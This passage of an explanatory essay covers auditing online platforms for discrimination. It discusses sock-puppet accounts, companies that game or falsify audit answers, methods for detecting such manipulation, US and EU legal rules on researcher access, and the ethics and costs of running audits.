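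A platform may also leave a suspected bot's account open but treat it differently. If a job site shows every suspected bot the same generic page, an audit could miss real discrimination. If it flags more of the female accounts than the male ones, the audit could find a gap that real women never experience. AlgorithmWatch adds that bots running in a computer's browser may get different recommendations than people using the app do. Auditors try to make their accounts imitate ordinary use, but they can't be sure that the platform treats them as ordinary. They can check this by having some real people carry out the same tasks.

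### Platforms that behave well for the auditor

A platform that recognises an audit could also change its answers to pass. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of ads. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for when looking for scam ads. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what came up. As a result, the regulators' searches became a poor measure of how many scam ads were running in Japan.

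A company can also answer honestly and change its system afterwards. Yan and Zhang asked what an auditor could do about that in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022). In their set-up, a regulator sends a company's model some cases, sees its decisions and estimates the gap between two groups' approval rates. The company may later switch to another model, but only one that would have made the same decisions on those cases.

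Random sampling can fail this test. Suppose a lender has 200 female applicants. The auditor checks 100 of them at random and finds that the lender approves 50. An estimate of 50% for all the women is probably about right on that day. But the lender can then reject or approve all of the other 100 without contradicting any answer it gave, so the true approval rate could end up anywhere from 25% to 75%.

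Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if no permitted switch can make its estimate wrong by more than a chosen margin ε:

|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h in H that gives the same answers on S

Here S is the set of questions, μ̂ is the auditor's estimate of the gap, μ(h) is the gap under model h, and H is the family of models the company might use.

Choosing the questions well can greatly reduce the number an auditor needs if H is small. Suppose an auditor knows that a job site shows senior posts to everyone with at least t years of experience, where t is a whole number from 1 to 16. The auditor can find t in four questions by starting in the middle of the range and halving it each time. If the site shows senior posts to someone with seven years of experience but not to someone with six, t must be seven. The site can't change the cut-off afterwards without contradicting one of those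 answers.

The paper's main result is a general version of this strategy. The auditor picks each question to minimise the number still needed in the worst case, and stops once all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. Yan and Zhang prove that no other deterministic strategy has a better worst case. Finding the best question takes too much computation to be practical, so they also give a randomised method that is easier to run but needs more questions, by a factor that grows slowly with the number of possible models.

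The strategy is much less useful against a model that could follow almost any rule. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room such a company has after an audit. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B the number of people the auditor can check, and s the size of the larger group. The company can then increase the gap by at least

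(N − B) / s

if N is larger than B. Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and approves 500 men and 400 women, a gap of ten percentage points. It could widen the gap by approving the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 400 approved women, so N is 900. If the auditor checks 300 people, the lender can still add (900 − 300)/1,000, or 60 points.

This is a worst case, because no ordinary lender wants the widest possible gap between men and women. Verma and colleagues found smaller increases than the formula gives when they experimented with real types of model. The formula is better read as a limit on what an auditor can certify from a sample of answers than as a forecast of what companies will do.

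### Catching false answers

Neither of those papers deals with a company that lies during the audit itself. Godinot and colleagues show that such a company would need few false answers to hide a gap between groups. In an audit with 200 people from each group, each false answer can shift the measured gap by half a percentage point, so two are enough to hide a gap of one point.

An auditor can mix in check questions, for which they already know the true answer from another source. If m of the n answers are false and there are k check questions that the company can't recognise, the chance of catching at least one lie is

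1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With two false answers in 400, even 50 check questions would catch the company only 22% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of questions. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve some of the answers without the company learning which. In a simulation with data on criminal defendants, a company that wanted to hide half of a 16-point racial gap had to falsify 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 under the new protocol. With 50 check questions, the chance of catching the company rose from 68% to 90%.

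That improvement depends on how cautious the company is. The company can't know which answers the auditor will retrieve, so it needs a safety margin, and the 156 false answers are enough to remove the whole gap in the larger set. A company that accepts roughly even odds of failing could falsify half as many. It would then be lying about the same share of answers as in the ordinary audit and would be no easier to catch. The protocol also needs a regulator who can make the company take part, so an outside auditor working without permission can't use it.

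Auditors also have to keep their information secret. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that a platform that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always give ones that look both fair and honest, if such answers exist. To have a chance of detecting the deception, the auditor needs a private set of cases with known outcomes rather than a public dataset.

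Sock puppets and crowdsourced audits can supply that private information. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing the answers a platform gives through its official audit interface with what its ordinary users see. If the official interface shows men and women five well-paid jobs each, but ordinary-looking accounts show men five and women three, one of the sources is misleading.

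The sources don't have to match perfectly. Suppose the auditor guesses each user's gender from a first name and is right 94.2% of the time. An honest platform would then produce about 58 mismatches in 1,000 comparisons, and rarely more than 75, so 100 would be suspicious. But the auditor has to measure the accuracy independently, because a platform that supplied the figure could claim 90% and explain away all 100 mismatches. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a related threat, in which several auditors pool their results and one of them secretly works with the platform.

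### What US courts have decided

In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing to sock puppets partly because of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If a website's terms of service determined who was authorised, giving a false name could be a federal crime.

Sandvig and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016. They wanted to test employment websites for race and gender discrimination using fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington held that merely violating a consumer website's terms isn't a crime under the Act. The judge dismissed the case as moot because the planned research wasn't criminal. He didn't decide whether the First Amendment protects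 such research, and other courts don't have to follow his reading of the Act.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use. The court held, six to three, that he hadn't exceeded authorised access. The phrase covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they're entitled to see.

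That helps auditors, but the court expressly left open whether contracts and policies, and not only technical barriers, can put something off limits. Continuing an audit after a company objects is riskier than breaking its general terms of service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found Power Ventures liable under the Act because it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

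Neither *Sandvig* nor *Van Buren* stops a platform from closing an auditor's accounts or suing for breach of contract. In 2022, a California court found that hiQ, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement when it scraped the site and its contractors used fake accounts. HiQ was not a research group, but the agreement made no exception for research. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2024), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, report Sandvig's view that the ruling in his case was too narrow. Companies can still threaten to sue, and researchers may be unable to afford a case they would win.

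X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform, partly over how the group collected data. A company that sues for breach of contract usually has to show what losses the breach caused. X was seeking damages for harm to its reputation without having to prove defamation. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was "far more concerned about CCDH's speech than it is its data collection methods" (Fortune, 2024). X said it would appeal, according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

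### X against Media Matters

X's lawsuit over test accounts has progressed further. In November 2023, the watchdog group Media Matters reported that X had been placing ads for companies including Apple and IBM next to pro-Nazi posts, and published screenshots. Several large advertisers stopped advertising on X. X sued Media Matters within days, claiming business disparagement and interference with its contracts.

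According to X, Media Matters set up an account whose feed combined big advertisers with accounts that posted extreme content, then kept refreshing it until ads appeared beside the posts it wanted (Wccftech's *The "Thermonuclear Lawsuit" Lobbed By Elon Musk's X Against Media Matters*). X's complaint said that the account received 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as a typical user, and that hardly anyone else had seen the same pairings. Media Matters stood by its report, arguing that the ads had appeared beside those posts even though X had assured advertisers that their brands were protected.

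Both accounts can be true. As with the Instagram tests, a single profile showed what the system could do, but not how often it does so for ordinary users, which advertisers would also want to know. An auditor can prevent much of this dispute by publishing which accounts the test profile followed, how many times it refreshed the feed and how many ads it received in total.

The lawsuit has heavily burdened Media Matters even without a verdict. In April 2026, after a long dispute, a federal judge in Texas ordered it to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). By mid-2026 the case was heading for trial.

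The FTC also opened an investigation into Media Matters. A federal court blocked it in 2025, ruling that it was retaliatory and violated free speech rights, according to Tech Edition's *Court halts FTC probe into Media Matters dispute with X* (2025). The litigation continued into 2026, when civil liberties groups filed a brief supporting Media Matters (ACLU of DC, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2026).

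### Facebook against volunteers' browser extensions

Auditors who recruit real people don't need fake accounts, but platforms have acted against them too. New York University's Ad Observatory relied on volunteers who installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. In October 2020, Facebook told the researchers to shut the extension down and delete the data. In August 2021, it disabled their accounts, which cut off their access to Facebook's research tools.

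Facebook said the extension collected information about people who hadn't consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the FTC. An FTC official replied publicly that the settlement didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook's privacy concern had some basis, since an ad can carry the names of people who have reacted to it. But the researchers said they were collecting only the ads and the names of advertisers, who had paid for publicity.

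In Germany, AlgorithmWatch recruited about 1,500 volunteers to study which posts Instagram favoured, and reported in 2020 that pictures showing bare skin did better. In 2021, Facebook complained that the project broke its terms and data protection law. AlgorithmWatch, a small organisation, took this as a threat of legal action, so it ended the project and deleted its data. Facebook denied having threatened to sue.

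### A right to data in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to platforms' data, through two routes. The right applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so most job boards and insurers fall outside it.

Researchers can ask a platform for its publicly accessible data, such as public posts and their share counts, and the platform must provide it without undue delay. Both academics and researchers at non-profit organisations qualify, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

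Vetted researchers can also get internal data. They apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. This route opened in practice on 29 October 2025, when detailed rules took effect. The rules set up a common application portal, require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, and give examples of what researchers might request, including data used to personalise recommendations and the results of platforms' own A/B tests.

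Discrimination researchers could learn things from those records that no outside audit can reveal, such as whether a job site's developers had tested a new ranking system and seen women's results get worse. But Article 40 doesn't expressly allow anyone to run fake accounts, and a feed personalised for one user isn't obviously public data. An auditor who wants to check the records against what accounts receive may still have to break the platform's terms of service.

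The European Commission first enforced the public-data rule on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for breaking that rule and for its misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate ad archive. The Commission found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and that its application process put up unnecessary barriers. It gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing its ad archive and researchers' access. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. In October 2025, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also making it too hard for researchers to get public data.

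### What official audits leave untested

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year, but each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) analyses the public versions of the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firms EY and KPMG wrote the reports, following a standard that grew out of financial auditing. The table shows how they checked three of the rules.

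| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Minors don't get ads based on profiling | Said the sorting of minors and adults was reasonably accurate, without giving a figure | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of an open Commission case |
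| Ads don't target people using sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Checked that advertisers couldn't select such data | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

None of the checks on ads compared what different accounts received. An advertiser who can't select "gay men" might still reach mostly gay men by selecting a set of interests. The delivery system might also show the ad mostly to gay men without the advertiser choosing that audience, much as Facebook's system chose audiences for job ads. An auditor who checks only the targeting options would miss both. The confidential versions of the reports may describe more testing, but the public can't use it to judge the platforms.

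Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok's auditors reached a negative conclusion where they admitted they lacked evidence, while YouTube's reached a positive one for a claim without supporting figures. With only four reports, this could be a coincidence. If it's a pattern, it rewards auditors for sounding more certain than they are.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* reports that auditors in the first audit of X had to cut back their planned tests of the recommender system because the experts they needed weren't available. The law doesn't define some of the terms auditors have to apply, so platforms often supplied their own definitions. Snap took "easily accessible" to mean available to all users, while Pinterest's definition included a pop-up on the homepage and access with one click.

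Solarova and colleagues propose adding sock-puppet tests, such as the comparison of minors and adults already tried on TikTok, to the official audits. This would fill the audits' most obvious gap. But if the platform knows which accounts belong to its auditor, it could again manipulate the results, so people it hasn't hired should still do some of the testing.

### Deception and bystanders

A sock-puppet audit deliberately deceives a platform that hasn't agreed to take part, and researchers normally need strong reasons to do that. One reason is that asking for consent would warn the platform, and the research on manipulation shows how little it would have to change to pass the audit. Another is the lack of alternatives. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* points out that anyone could once see what a newspaper printed or a shop displayed in its window, while only its user can see a personalised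 feed. Banks are also secretive, but they have to undergo stress tests and independent audits.

Sandvig has argued that online audits are easier to justify than in-person ones. A landlord spends time showing a flat to a tester who will never rent it, whereas a few hundred extra accounts place very little burden on a large platform. Urman and colleagues reply that this ignores the platform's other users. Fake posts may stay online for years, and a researcher who tests a platform's moderation by posting offensive content may hurt the people who come across it. Harmless ads are less of a concern, because users see many ads anyway.

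The harm a job-board audit does depends largely on whether it only collects search results or also submits applications. Searching a job site and saving the results takes up almost nobody's time. In Zhang and Kuhn's audit of Chinese job boards, 2,240 profiles each applied to about 30 jobs, for a total of about 67,000 applications. If recruiters spent a minute on each, they lost more than 1,100 hours, and the fake applicants may have drawn attention away from some real ones. An auditor who only wanted to know whether the boards used gender could have stopped at the first job lists, before applying for anything.

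False data can also affect what real people see. A hundred fake accounts won't change a recommender system with millions of users, but they could affect who sees an ad that only 20 people have viewed. If the accounts all click on one small employer's vacancy, the site may rank it as more popular than it is and show it to people who don't want it. Auditors can reduce this risk by spreading their clicks over many items, running no more accounts than they need and withdrawing any fake applications promptly.

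### Who can afford to run an audit

Researchers in insecure jobs may be the least able to run audits because they have the most to lose. Urman and colleagues describe university legal departments that routinely refuse to approve audits and ethics committees that say the matter is outside their remit. Researchers often go ahead without formal approval, and then have no clear protection if a company objects. A professor with a permanent post can take that risk more easily than someone on a short contract, whose visa may depend on getting another contract.

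Platforms have little reason to make audits easier. TikTok's terms allowed scraping for non-commercial purposes in 2021, but banned it for any purpose by the end of 2022. One researcher got permission from a large platform to collect data, but when the researcher asked the platform to confirm this for a journal, its lawyers advised against doing so.

Official access to platform data is also unequal. Urman and colleagues helped students apply for Twitter's research data, and Twitter approved some applications but rejected nearly identical ones. Meta worked with outside academics on experiments that altered users' Facebook feeds, and all 19 academics on one of the resulting papers worked at American institutions. Urman and colleagues suspect that such imbalances partly explain why most audits study Western platforms and English-language content.

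They also reject the assumption that researchers always represent the public. Researchers gain publications and promotions from audits, and a striking result helps a career more than a null one. This is a reason to involve the people an audit is meant to protect in choosing what to test and deciding which risks to bystanders are acceptable. Platforms have a more direct interest in the result than any researcher, so researchers' career incentives are a weak reason to let platforms decide who may test them.
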